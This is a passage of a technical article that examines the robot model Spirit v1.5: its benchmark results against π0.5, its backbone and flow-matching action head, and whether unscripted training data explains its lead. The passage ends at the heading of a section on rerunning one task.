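The accuracy of the estimates depends on the network that makes them. Ji and colleagues tested several candidates on 1,800 pairs of moments, each pair from the same recording. The task was to identify whether the later moment showed progress or a setback. Robo-Dopamine, the model family that the project uses for Table30, was right 83% of the time. General-purpose models did worse, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 66% and GPT-5.2 at 53%, where guessing would get 50%. But Robo-Dopamine was less accurate on recordings of real robots, which are what Table30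 consists of. On those, it was right 66% of the time when the change was small and just under 80% when it was larger. That is good enough to spot broad patterns over many rollouts, but a poor basis for overruling a human tester on a single rollout.

Rescoring the videos also cannot show whether the January lead was luck, because it uses the same rollouts, but it can show whether a model's failures were near misses. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026), from the same project, does this for Spirit v1.5 on another benchmark, RoboDojo. On real robots, Spirit v1.5 reached the quarter mark in 67% of rollouts, the halfway mark in 29% and the three-quarter mark in 7.5%, and it completed none. π0.5 reached the three-quarter mark in 39% and completed 17%.

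## How does Spirit v1.5 turn images and an instruction into movement?

In every rollout, Spirit v1.5 repeats a short cycle. A vision-language backbone processes the latest camera images and the written instruction. Its output guides a second network, the action head, which produces a chunk of 60 future movements by default. A program then converts the chunk into commands for the robot in use and sends them to RoboChallenge's queue.

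*Spirit-v1.5 (Base)* (2026), Spirit AI's page for the model weights, lists the backbone as Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, made by Alibaba's Qwen team, and the action head as a diffusion transformer. Neither this page nor the company's code page gives the size of the action head, the image resolution, the number of training steps or the computing power used for training. On both pages, the company asks users to cite its blog post about training data, and there seems to be no technical report. Users can count the parameters and read the code in the release, but only the company can supply the training figures.

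### What goes in

The model receives two or three camera images at a time, depending on the robot. The instruction never varies within a task. Spirit AI's code lists each task with the wording of its instruction, the type of robot and the kind of command the robot takes.

It is less clear whether the model also receives the robot's position (its joint angles or the location of its gripper). RoboChallenge sends the joint angles along with the images. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models: A Life-Cycle Survey of Design, Training and Deployment* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), most VLAs for robot arms use the robot's position. π0.5 is one of them. Spirit AI describes the input only as "current observations" and text, which may or may not include the robot's position.

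Spirit AI had experimental evidence for leaving out the robot's position. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, a study by Spirit AI and several universities, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. The model succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height and in none at 72 or 90 cm. When the researchers adjusted the reported gripper height to compensate for the new table height, the same model succeeded every time. It had evidently learned to act at certain gripper heights instead of using the images to locate the pen. A version trained without the robot's position succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. With extra wide-angle cameras on the wrist, it succeeded in 29 of 30 at 90 cm.

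On the website *Hi, I'm Juntu Zhao*, the study's first author lists an internship with the company's VLA team and announces the release of v1.5. The finding may therefore have influenced the model, but Spirit AI's pages don't mention it. The finding would probably matter little on Table30, where testers match the starting scene to a recorded demonstration. In the study, both versions put the pen away every time when the table was at its original height. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a model that relies on cameras alone, without the robot's position, may need more fine-tuning when the background changes.

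### The backbone

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists standard versions of Qwen3-VL from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, all of which take text, images and video. Spirit AI chose the 4-billion version. The "Instruct" in its name means that the Qwen team had trained it further to follow instructions. A small backbone is practical for a robot because the network has to run again for every chunk. *ScaleVLA* (2026), however, describes a robot model with a backbone of 552 billion parameters.

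The backbone cuts each image into small patches and represents each patch, and each piece of the instruction, as a list of numbers called a token. According to *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a paper on another robot model with the same backbone, each token has 2,560 numbers, and the network revises them in 36 successive layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens, so the word "cup" in the instruction can affect how the network represents the part of the image that shows a cup.

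Qwen3-VL ordinarily turns the result into text, but a VLA passes the tokens, or features, to an action head instead. The head starts with random weights, and Kadam and Parsa note that its early errors can damage what the backbone has already learned if both networks train together. One remedy, called knowledge insulation, stops the action head's corrections from reaching the backbone, which learns from a simplified form of the movements. *ScaleVLA* avoids the problem by leaving the backbone unchanged. Spirit AI does not say on its two pages how it handled the problem.

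### The action head

A diffusion model learns to produce something by removing noise from it. Image generators that work this way start with random static and refine it in steps until a picture appears. A robot's action head produces a table of numbers instead of a picture. For the two-armed Aloha, a chunk of 60 movements needs 60 rows of 14 numbers, or 840 in total. The head starts with random values and refines them all together.

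Some VLAs predict the numbers directly instead of using diffusion, which is faster but can fail when there is more than one good answer. If half of the demonstrators moved a cup to the left of a kettle and half moved it to the right, a network trained to minimise its average squared error may output a path between the two, straight into the kettle. A diffusion head's first step may also be a compromise, but as the numbers get closer to one of the two routes, the later steps move them towards that route. Different random starts can produce different routes, each usable.

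A transformer, such as the backbone, is a network built from layers of attention, and a diffusion transformer is one that does this kind of refinement. Each movement in the chunk is a token. Through self-attention, the movements exchange information so that the tenth fits the ninth and eleventh. *HiFi-UMI* found that the standard version of its action head lacked self-attention and added it. The head also needs information about the scene. In many designs, this comes through cross-attention, in which each movement token draws on the backbone's features. *ScaleVLA* alternates the two kinds of attention over 32 layers.

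### Diffusion or flow matching?

A diffusion transformer can be trained with either diffusion or flow matching, so you can't tell from the name how the head learns. In diffusion, the network usually learns to predict the noise added to an example. In flow matching, a newer method, it learns a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction each number should change to go in a straight line from noise to a real movement. *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) credits flow matching with more efficient training and more stable results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a diffusion transformer trained with flow matching in GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's robot model.

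Spirit AI does not say on either page whether the model uses flow matching or diffusion. Flow matching is more likely. Kadam and Parsa call it the current default in leading systems, and Spirit AI acknowledges borrowing code from openpi, Physical Intelligence's public code for its π models, which use flow matching. But some well-known VLAs, including CogACT, have diffusion heads, so confirming this would require checking the training objective in the code.

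The following objective is the one in *HiFi-UMI*. It shows how flow matching works on the same backbone, though Spirit v1.5's settings may differ. Training first mixes a real chunk with noise:

x = (1 − τ)ε + τa

The head then tries to predict the velocity, and training reduces the loss L:

L = E ‖v<sub>θ</sub>(x, τ, z) − (a − ε)‖²

The symbols mean:

- **a:** a chunk of movements from a demonstration, scaled to a standard range
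- **ε:** a table of random numbers of the same shape, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1
- **τ:** the position on the line from noise (0) to the real chunk (1)
- **x:** the mixture of the two at that position
- **z:** the backbone's features for the images and the instruction
- **v<sub>θ</sub>:** the velocity that the head predicts, where θ stands for its weights
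- **‖ ‖²:** the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the chunk
- **E:** the average over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ

The correct velocity is a − ε because the whole distance from the noise to the real chunk is covered in one unit of τ. *HiFi-UMI* picks low values of τ more often than high ones, so the head trains more on very noisy chunks. Descriptions of π0.5 often reverse the scale, as *See Less, Specify More* (2026) does, with noise at 1 and the real movement at 0, but the method is the same.

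When the robot is working there is no demonstration to copy, so the head starts from noise at τ = 0 and repeats one rule:

x<sub>new</sub> = x + δ v<sub>θ</sub>(x, τ, z)

Here δ is the step size, 1 divided by the number of steps, and τ rises by δ with each step. More steps follow the predicted path more closely but take longer. *HiFi-UMI* uses eight steps and *ScaleVLA* uses four. Spirit AI gives no number on either page.

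### One step in numbers

For example, one number in the chunk might be the target angle of one joint. If its scaled value in a demonstration is 0.6 and the random starting value is −1.0, the correct velocity is 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6.

Suppose τ is 0.25 during training. The mixture is 0.75 × (−1.0) + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.6. The head receives −0.6, the value of τ and the backbone's features. If it predicts a velocity of 1.3, the squared error for this number is (1.3 − 1.6)² = 0.09, and training adjusts the weights to make the error smaller.

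In use, the model takes eight steps, so δ is 0.125. If the head correctly predicts a velocity of 1.6, the first step moves the value from −1.0 to −1.0 + 0.125 × 1.6 = −0.8, and seven more such steps bring it to 0.6. If the first prediction is too low, at 1.2, the value moves only to −0.85. Later steps can correct this error because the head predicts again from the new value, and a velocity of about 1.66 over the remaining seven steps would still bring it to 0.6.

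Finally, the program undoes the scaling. If this joint ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 radians in the demonstrations, and the program scaled that range onto −1 to 1, then 0.6 corresponds to 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.0 radian.

### From the chunk to the robot

A single-armed UR5 needs fewer numbers per movement than the Aloha. π0.5 handles this by always predicting 32 numbers and filling unused places with zeros, according to *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Spirit AI's task list records which kind of robot and command each task uses, so the company's program can convert the model's output accordingly. Some robot models predict target joint angles, while others predict how far the gripper should move from its current position. To convert gripper movements into joint angles, a program also needs the arm's current position, even if the model never uses it.

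When starting the program, the user can change how many rows it sends to the queue. Training normally fixes how many movements a model predicts, so this setting probably controls how many of them the program uses. Spirit AI's example, for clearing items from a desk into a basket, sets it to 60.

### What chunks gain and cost

Spirit AI does not state on either page how long a 60-movement chunk lasts. RoboChallenge's demonstrations have 30 frames a second, so the chunk would last two seconds if each movement lasts one frame. At 50 movements a second, it would last 1.2 seconds.

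Returning movements in chunks lets a model control a robot that needs commands more often than the model runs. Kadam and Parsa note that many VLAs run only a few times a second, while robots need tens of commands a second to move smoothly. A model that runs four times a second and returns one movement each time can send only four commands a second. If it returns 60 each time, it produces up to 240 a second, which is more than enough.

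Chunks also limit the build-up of errors. A slightly wrong movement puts the arm somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover, which makes later predictions worse. With 60 movements per prediction, a task as long as the benchmark's 56-second sample recording takes 28 predictions instead of 1,680. The movements within each chunk are consistent with one another because the model produces them together.

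The disadvantage is that by the end of a two-second chunk, the arm is acting on images that are two seconds old, plus the time the model took to compute. If the gripper misses a cup half a second into the chunk, the arm carries on for another second and a half as if it held the cup, because the team cannot withdraw queued movements. This matters less on Table30 than it would in a busy kitchen, since most objects stay still until the robot touches them, though cloth and loose rubbish are less predictable.

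Shorter chunks would let the robot react sooner but might make it stop more often. Spirit AI adapted its code for running tests from RoboChallenge's sample code, which waits for the queue to empty before requesting new images. If the company kept that behaviour, the arm paused after every chunk. With 20 movements per chunk, the number *HiFi-UMI* uses, the 56-second task would take 84 chunks instead of 28.

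### How the design differs from π0.5

Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 have the same general structure. Many of the details that might separate them are missing from Spirit AI's two pages:

| | Spirit v1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, about 4 billion parameters | PaliGemma, about 3 billion parameters |
| Action head | Diffusion transformer, size not stated | Transformer with about 300 million parameters |
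| Link between them | Not stated | Shared attention in every layer |
| Training method for movements | Not stated, probably flow matching | Flow matching |
| Refinement steps | Not stated | Apparently 10 by default |
| Text before movement | None mentioned | Predicts a short subtask first |

The number of steps for π0.5 comes from OpenTau, an open-source library with its own version of the π models. Its notes on π0.6, the next model, describe five steps as half the previous default.

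*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes two common ways to link a backbone to an action head. In π0.5, the movement tokens in each layer of the head attend directly to the backbone's tokens from the same layer. The backbone can process the images once and store the results, so only the smaller head has to run again at each refinement step. GR00T N1.7 instead uses a separate diffusion transformer with cross-attention, which lets the head have any number of layers regardless of the backbone.

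This affects how easily a company can change its backbone. When Physical Intelligence moved to a newer backbone for π0.6, the action head grew to about 860 million parameters to match the backbone's depth, according to OpenTau's notes. *ScaleVLA* compared several backbones with the same head and had to change only the width of the head's input. Spirit AI's term "diffusion transformer" suggests a separate head with cross-attention, but this is not certain. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) also uses a Qwen backbone and flow matching, but its action head puts the backbone's features and the noisy movements into one sequence and applies self-attention across it.

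A clearer difference is that π0.5 can write its next step as a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, before it moves. Spirit AI describes its model as going straight from observations and an instruction to movements. Subtasks are probably more useful for cleaning a whole kitchen than for Table30, where each task has one fixed instruction.

None of the parts that Spirit AI describes is new. The Qwen team made the backbone, action chunks date from a 2023 system called ACT, and several earlier VLAs had diffusion-transformer heads. Spirit AI calls its design "unified" in contrast to chains of separate programs, but π0.5 is unified in the same sense. Spirit v1.5's backbone is newer and somewhat larger than π0.5's, which may have helped, but testing this would require training the same action head on both backbones with the same data. Without such a test, the architecture is a weak explanation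 for Spirit v1.5's lead, and Spirit AI puts more emphasis on its unscripted training data.

### Memory and image resolution

The first models on Table30 did worst on tasks where the same picture can appear at different stages. Spirit v1.5 seems to have the same limitation, since Spirit AI describes its input as current observations only. The backbone could accept a video of the last few seconds, so the limitation comes from how the company uses it. But long histories require more computing, and models trained on them can pick up misleading cues, according to Kadam and Parsa. For example, a model might learn to keep doing whatever it was doing a moment ago, because demonstrators usually did.

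Even so, Spirit v1.5 nearly always pressed the three buttons in order, but it never watered the plant. Both tasks probably require some memory, since they are the two for which *DM0* added progress tracking. Spirit v1.5 may have done better on the buttons because a two-second chunk can carry the arm from one button to the next without a new image, whereas watering takes longer and the kettle may look much the same before and after pouring. Running the button task again with shorter chunks would test this.

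Precise tasks depend more on image resolution. RoboChallenge's default image size, which *HiFi-UMI* also uses with the same backbone, is 224 by 224 pixels. If the main camera's image covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm, so a network plug about 12 mm wide is less than three pixels across. The camera near the gripper gives a closer view, but it may not show the plug and socket together. π0.6 takes images of 448 by 448 pixels, which would halve the width each pixel covers.

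Low resolution may have contributed to Spirit v1.5's failures with the network cable and the QR code, but it cannot fully explain them, because π0.5 sometimes succeeded at both tasks with 224-pixel images.

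## Does unscripted training data explain the result?

Spirit AI attributes Spirit v1.5's performance mainly to the recordings it used for pretraining. Its blog post on the model is titled "Clean Data Is the Enemy of Great Robot Foundation Models", where clean data means scripted, carefully selected demonstrations. The company says it trained v1.5 largely on recordings of operators who had a broad goal and decided for themselves how to reach it. Its January press release supports this explanation with one experiment, which did not involve Table30. Independent studies also find that varied data helps, but they offer much less evidence that messy data does.

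### A scripted session and an unscripted one

Suppose a company wants a robot to learn to put a cup on a coaster. In a scripted session, an operator steers the arm from a fixed starting position to the cup, closes the gripper, puts the cup on the coaster and moves the arm back. A helper returns the cup to roughly where it was, and the operator repeats the task, perhaps hundreds of times. If the cup slips, the team deletes that recording.

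In an unscripted session, the operator's only instruction might be "tidy up after breakfast". They might lift the cup, find the coaster under a newspaper, hold a jam jar with one gripper while screwing on the lid with the other, then drop a spoon and pick it up again. The arm never returns to a starting position between these actions. According to Spirit AI, a single session can include grasping, inserting, twisting, opening containers and two-handed work. In *千寻智能韩峰涛：完美数据教不出能干活的人形机器人*, a July 2026 interview in China's Securities Times (证券时报), Han gives examples of what the company calls "dirty data", such as a bottle slipping out of the gripper, something hiding the target, or someone interrupting the job.

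Training on unscripted data makes sense because a model that learns by imitation learns only from the situations in its recordings. If every recorded grip succeeds, the model has no example to follow when one of its own grips eventually fails. Scripted recordings also start each skill from a standard position, whereas a robot in the middle of a long job has to start from wherever the last step left its arm. In Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, robot makers make a related complaint about commercial data, saying that data-collection centres lack the complexity of real factories.

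The argument against is that the model may copy the fumble along with the recovery. *具身数采隐性账本高昂* (喻, 2026) reports a case from an industry meeting in Shanghai. A team at Ant Group's robotics company was teaching a robot to pick up parcels, a fairly simple task. Its operators moved in different ways, some slowly and hesitantly, and the model learned to hesitate too, stopping halfway through its reach. Training worked only after the fastest operator recorded a few hundred new demonstrations.

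Both arguments could be right, because they concern different stages of training. The parcel team wanted a model for one task, while Spirit AI's claim is about pretraining. RoboChallenge supplies repeated demonstrations of each Table30 task for fine-tuning, so Spirit v1.5 most likely finished its training on fairly clean data.

### The company's experiment

Spirit AI ran an ablation, a test that changes or removes one ingredient and keeps the rest the same. It pretrained one model on scripted data and another on unscripted data, then fine-tuned both on tasks that were new to them. The model pretrained on unscripted data learned the new tasks faster and reached a lower validation error, meaning its predictions were closer to recordings it had not trained on.

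The press release illustrates this with a chart but doesn't give the hours of data, the list of tasks or the error values. It says only that the improvement in training time was significant, which could mean the unscripted model needed half as many training steps or 10% fewer.

It is also unclear whether the identical "data budgets" mentioned in Spirit AI's release were measured in hours, number of recordings or money. In 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), a report on a panel discussion, Lian He of the simulation company Lightwheel says that a skilled operator who works 8 to 10 hours usually produces usable video for only a third to a half of that time. Preparation, breakdowns and mistakes take up the rest. An unscripted session needs fewer resets, and its mistakes stay in the data. If Spirit AI matched the two sets by working hours, the unscripted set may have contained more material.

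A bigger problem is that unscripted recordings differ from scripted ones in many ways at once. They cover more tasks and objects, combine skills, contain mistakes and let the operator set the pace. The release concludes that "task diversity, rather than task purity" is what matters, but the experiment it describes changed both. A third model, pretrained on scripted demonstrations of as many tasks, would have shown whether the mistakes helped or the model learned from the variety despite them.

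### What validation error leaves out

Researchers measure validation error by giving the model images from a recording that they kept out of training, then comparing the movements it predicts with what the operator did. A lower error on new tasks is a sign that the model learned something useful in pretraining, and the test is easy to run because no robot has to move.

A model with a lower average error can still perform worse on a robot. Suppose model A's gripper position is off by 2 mm throughout a recording. Model B's is off by 0.5 mm for 98% of the time, but by 10 mm in the remaining 2%, when the gripper closes on a network plug. The mean squared error is 4 for A and 0.98 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.2 for B, so B scores better even though it misses the plug.

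Validation error also doesn't measure how the model's mistakes build up, because every image used in validation comes from the operator's run, not from the model's own movements. Recordings of recoveries should help most after mistakes have built up, so validation error could even understate the benefit of unscripted data.

Spirit AI's head of pretraining, Guo Junliang, made a similar point on the panel. He said a language model can score fairly well with an answer that merely looks reasonable, but a robot movement that is off by a few millimetres can ruin everything after it. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), a post about another robot model, describes prediction accuracy as only one influence on success, alongside the hardware setup, data collection and deployment.

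The experiment supports the claim that unscripted data speeds up fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether, or by how much, that data improved the Table30 results, because the release reports no Table30 run for the model with scripted pretraining. Faster learning may also matter less on the benchmark than in a new factory, since a team can fine-tune for as long as it likes on up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task.

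### Which kinds of variety help?

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) separately examined variety in tasks, robots and operators. They used AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million recordings from over 100 settings, all made with one type of robot.

For the experiment on tasks, they pretrained the robot model GO-1 on three samples of the same size, each a tenth of the collection. They then fine-tuned all three versions on the same data for four jobs: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. Each version made 120 attempts, ten at each job in each of three conditions (familiar, with changed objects and surroundings, and with visual distractions). A score of 1 means the robot completed every action.

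| Pretraining sample | What it contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the settings | Few places | 0.33 |
| The most relevant tenth of the tasks | Many places, few skills | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | Many places and skills | 0.46 |

The most varied sample gave the best results even though only 59% of its recordings involved the skills that the four jobs required, against 71% in the sample of relevant tasks. Further tests suggested that varied scenes helped a model cope with changed conditions more than varied skills did. These results support Spirit AI's advice to record many things instead of perfecting a few.

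But AgiBot World is clean data. Skilled operators recorded it under standard procedures, and checkers verified the results. A company could get much of the benefit of variety by writing more scripts and using them in more places. Unscripted recording may still be a cheaper way to get that variety. Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told the Shanghai meeting that data suppliers prefer to record many similar demonstrations in one place, because that spreads the setup cost, while the people who train models want variety.

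Pretraining on many types of robot was unnecessary. GO-1, pretrained only on the AgiBot robot, adapted well to others. As the researchers added fine-tuning data, it improved faster than models pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of recordings from 22 types of robot, including the one used in the test. Shi and colleagues conclude that high-quality, consistent recordings from a single robot can be enough, not that a single robot is always better.

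Variety among operators could do harm. They differ in the path they choose and in how fast they move along it. A second path gives the robot another useful way to do the job, but differences in speed mostly interfere with training, because the same image may precede a long movement in one recording and a short one in the next. Shi and colleagues built a version of GO-1 that removes the differences in speed but keeps those in path. It performed 15% better, the gain they would have expected from 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

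That result is awkward for Spirit AI because operators without a script can set their own pace. The company may have a way to handle this, but the press release doesn't describe one. Some of the study's researchers work at AgiBot, which has its own reasons to prefer standardised data. Still, the parcel robot's hesitation fits the researchers' explanation well.

### A model with no robot pretraining

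Another study raises the possibility that Spirit v1.5 did not need unusual data to beat π0.5. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a very simple action head to Qwen3-VL-4B, the same size and family of model that Spirit AI lists as its backbone. They fine-tuned the model directly on the tasks, without pretraining it on robot data.

On RoboChallenge's eleven ARX-5 tasks, in the generalist setting, StarVLA-α succeeded in 33.6% of rollouts (37 of 110) and π0.5 in 12.7% (14 of 110). Their progress scores were 54.5 and 27.6. StarVLA-α did better on eight tasks and worse on two, opening the drawer and wiping the table. Neither model folded the dishcloth. StarVLA-α found the green boxes in six of ten rollouts and put the shoes on the rack in five, while π0.5 failed every rollout of both tasks.

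These figures can't be compared directly with Spirit v1.5's 50.33%, which covers thirty tasks on four types of robot in the easier task-specific setting. StarVLA-α was also compared with a weak opponent, the generalist version of π0.5 that volunteers had fine-tuned. But StarVLA-α arranged the paper cups twice and watered the plant once, while Spirit v1.5 never succeeded at either task, despite its pretraining and the easier setting. Three successes could be luck, but they count against the idea that good robot pretraining is essential for the difficult tasks.

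Ye and colleagues also tested robot pretraining directly in two simulators, RoboTwin (two-armed robots) and RoboCasa-GR1 (a humanoid). They pretrained the same model on each of three collections, then fine-tuned it with different amounts of data from the simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for the smallest and largest amounts.

| Robot pretraining | RoboTwin, least task data | RoboTwin, most task data | RoboCasa, 10 demonstrations per task | RoboCasa, 1,000 per task |
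|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 88.2 | 9.8 | 53.8 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 30.2 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 27.8 |
| InternData-A1 | 63.6 | 88.6 | 2.8 | 35.4 |
| RoboTwin with randomised scenes | 79.7 | 88.8 | 2.2 | 33.3 |

Pretraining helped when the data resembled the test and there was little task data. Pretraining on InternData-A1, which shares some of RoboTwin's robots, added 13 points with the least task data but less than half a point with the most. On RoboCasa, every pretraining dataset made the model worse, regardless of the amount of task data.

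Table30 has 1,000 demonstrations per task, which puts it closer to the columns with plenty of data. If real robots behave like these simulators, teams that fine-tune on the full set should gain little from any kind of pretraining. They may not, because simulators leave out much of what makes the real tasks hard. None of the three collections consists of long unscripted sessions, so Spirit AI could also argue that clean or badly matched data would be expected to produce poor results.

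The study's findings on action heads and backbone size are also relevant to Spirit v1.5's design. Three action heads that output continuous numbers, two of them using flow matching, gave similar results on the same backbone. Increasing the backbone from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters improved results considerably, but increasing it to 8 billion added less than 1%. A good 4-billion-parameter backbone with a competent action head seems to be enough for good results.

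### Alignment and clean-up

The Qwen team at Alibaba reached a more favourable view of robot pretraining. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 38,100 hours of data, all from open sources. Only about 11,400 hours are robot recordings, some of them simulated, and another 1,900 are first-person videos of people using their hands. The remaining 24,800 hours, about two thirds of the total, are synthetic. Software made them by replacing the hands in the human videos with drawn robot arms that made matching movements, for 15 combinations of arms.

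The Qwen team argues in its report that varied data is not enough and can even be harmful if the recordings are inconsistent. Two robots that each move a cup 5 cm to the right may record quite different numbers, because each measures positions from its own base. A network trained on both receives contradictory examples. The team therefore expresses movements relative to the camera, so that movements that look alike have similar numbers, and puts all robots' data into one common format. It calls this alignment and says it has to come before adding more data.

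The team also cleans the data by filtering for sudden jumps, extreme values and gripper positions that contradict the joint angles, and by comparing the video with the recorded movements and the instruction. People's hands move faster than remotely controlled robots, so the team slows the human videos down by a factor of 1.7 to 4, depending on the source. This addresses a version of the speed problem that Shi and colleagues found.

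This is compatible with "clean data is the enemy", because "clean" has two meanings here. The Qwen filters mostly target faulty recordings, such as a joint angle that jumps for no physical reason. Han's examples, such as the dropped bottle, are accurate recordings of things going wrong, so a team can keep them while deleting the faulty ones. Guo told the panel that labels have to suit the model and that a bare description of an action wastes much of what the model has learned from video, so Spirit AI probably does some cleaning of its own.

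Qwen-RobotManip took first place in Table30's generalist setting, with a relative improvement of 20%. Its result shows that a model can do very well with carefully cleaned data, but not that unscripted data would have done worse. The Qwen-RobotManip report also warns that ordinary benchmarks, where the test resembles the fine-tuning data, reveal little about pretraining, because models with no pretraining can match or beat heavily pretrained ones. Table30's task-specific setting has much the same weakness, so its results are weak evidence for Spirit AI's thesis.

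The two Qwen-based studies are not entirely independent. Jinhui Ye, the first author of *StarVLA-α*, also contributed to the Qwen report, and another of the paper's authors works at an Alibaba laboratory. Alibaba benefits if people believe its backbone is a good starting point for a robot model. This is more reason to doubt the studies' explanations than their success rates, which RoboChallenge's testers recorded.

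### How much data does Spirit AI have?

In a funding announcement six weeks after the ranking, Spirit AI (2026) claimed to have more than 200,000 hours of "interaction data" and said it planned to exceed a million by the end of the year. It also claimed that its wearable recording devices had cut the cost of collecting data by 90% compared with steering a robot by remote control. In the announcement, the company did not say how many of the hours were used to train v1.5, or how many came from robots.

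The cost claim is plausible. 喻 gives market prices of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour for remotely controlled robots and 100 to 200 yuan for portable devices, a saving of 60% to 90%. At those prices, 200,000 hours would cost 100 to 200 million yuan with robots and 20 to 40 million with portable devices. Processing costs extra, and for first-person video it costs about as much as the recording.

The million-hour target is more demanding because it required about 800,000 more hours in just over ten months, or 2,600 a day. If an operator produces 3 to 5 usable hours a day, as Lian's figures suggest, the company would need between 500 and 1,000 people recording seven days a week. It could need fewer if it counts unusable footage or videos from elsewhere. Peng Pai of the cleaning-robot company Coowa told the panel that the industry's million-hour figures often come from converting the amount of text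 used to train language models into hours, and that nobody can yet verify them.

An hour of data from a wearable device is also less useful for training a robot than an hour from a robot arm. Guo described Spirit AI's data as a pyramid, with internet videos of people at the base, demonstrations with handheld grippers in the middle, and recordings from real robots at the top. Ordinary videos of people do not record a robot gripper's movements or its contact with objects. Demonstrations with a handheld gripper are closer to robot data because the gripper resembles the end of the robot's arm.

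Guo added that once the company has enough recordings of an action, more recordings of it add almost nothing. By that standard, hours are a poor measure of the data's value, and counts of the different tasks, objects and places it covers would be more informative.

### Separating the explanations

Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 differ in their backbones, in the amount and kind of their pretraining data, and in who fine-tuned them. Any of these differences could have produced Spirit v1.5's lead. The contrast between clean and dirty data also doesn't separate the two models very well, since Physical Intelligence describes training on a varied mix of sources as the main principle behind π0.5.

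The backbone is a strong candidate explanation because StarVLA-α, which has one from the same family, beat a π0.5 entry without any robot pretraining. Fine-tuning is another. More than a third of the February gap came from the button task, where a faulty π0.5 checkpoint is a more likely cause than Spirit AI's recordings. There is hardly any evidence that the amount of data mattered, because the company has not said how much v1.5 used. The evidence for unscripted data comes from the company's experiment and, on the value of variety, from Shi and colleagues. Unscripted data is a reasonable hypothesis, but I think the backbone and fine-tuning are more likely explanations.

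Each explanation would need its own comparison:

| Possible cause | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Qwen3-VL and π0.5's PaliGemma | Action head, all training data, fine-tuning |
| Amount of data | Small and large samples of the same recordings | Backbone, mix of tasks, fine-tuning |
| Kind of data | Scripted and unscripted recordings | Backbone, usable hours, fine-tuning |
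| Care in fine-tuning | The organisers' π0.5 and one that Spirit AI's team prepares | Base model, demonstrations |

To test the thesis itself, Spirit AI could enter three versions of the same network on Table30: plain Qwen3-VL with an untrained action head, one pretrained on scripted data, and one pretrained on unscripted data. Testers would alternate between them without knowing which was which. Fine-tuning all three for every task would take about three months on one eight-processor machine, based on Yakefu and colleagues' rate of about a month per entry.

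The usual 300 rollouts per model would probably be too few to show whether the kind of training data matters. The standard error of a gap between two models is about 3 percentage points, so a difference of less than 6 could easily be chance. Spirit v1.5 led π0.5 by only 7.67 points, and the kind of data may account for just part of that. With 1,200 rollouts per model, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, and a difference of 3 or 4 would be less likely to be chance.

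Outsiders can already run a smaller test, because both Spirit v1.5's base model and plain Qwen3-VL are public. Fine-tuning the two in the same way would show how much Spirit AI's robot pretraining as a whole helps on Table30. It would not show whether unscripted data made the difference, because the company's January release does not include the model it pretrained on scripted data.

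## What was released, and can outsiders reproduce the result?

Spirit AI published enough in January 2026 for outsiders to rerun Spirit v1.5 on one of Table30's thirty tasks. To check the other 29, they would first have to fine-tune the base model without the company's training code or settings.

### What the release contains

Spirit AI's code page lists what the company released in January and what it planned to add by the end of March:

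| Item | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weights of the base model | Released |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Released |
| Program that connects the model to RoboChallenge | Released |
| Checkpoint fine-tuned to move objects into a box | Released |
| Fine-tuning code and instructions | Planned |
| Checkpoints for additional tasks | Planned |
| Pretraining code | Not mentioned |
| Pretraining data | Not mentioned |

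In April, the page still listed the planned items as coming. The company had not said how many more checkpoints it would publish, so even the full planned release might not have covered all 29 remaining tasks.

By July, outsiders could also train Spirit v1.5 with XPolicyLab, a shared code library that can train and run 30 robot models (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *RoboDojo*). The library saves them from writing their own training program, but it doesn't show which settings Spirit AI used for Table30.

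Spirit AI tested its code on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Running the model probably takes much less, since the 4-billion-parameter backbone needs about 8 GB at two bytes per parameter, plus some for the action head. Fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the model, because the training program also stores corrections and running averages for each parameter. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter, or 64 GB for the backbone alone.

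The page for the fine-tuned checkpoint, Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5-for-RoboChallenge-move-objects-into-box* (2026), lists exact versions for eight software packages. That should prevent some of the version mismatches that often make a model fail on someone else's computer.

The code repository includes a licence file, but the text of the two model pages does not mention a licence. A company that wants to use the weights in a product should check that the file covers them as well as the code.

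### Open weights and open source

Spirit AI calls the release open source, as does *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post by a robotics researcher. "Open weights" would be more exact. Open weights let anyone run a model, examine its structure and fine-tune it for a new task. Open source in the fuller sense also includes the training code, and either the training data or enough detail about it for a skilled person to build an equivalent model.

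Spirit v1.5 meets only the narrower definition. Outsiders can study the pretrained model, but they cannot repeat Spirit AI's pretraining or check whether the recordings include Table30's objects and tasks.

### Rerunning one task

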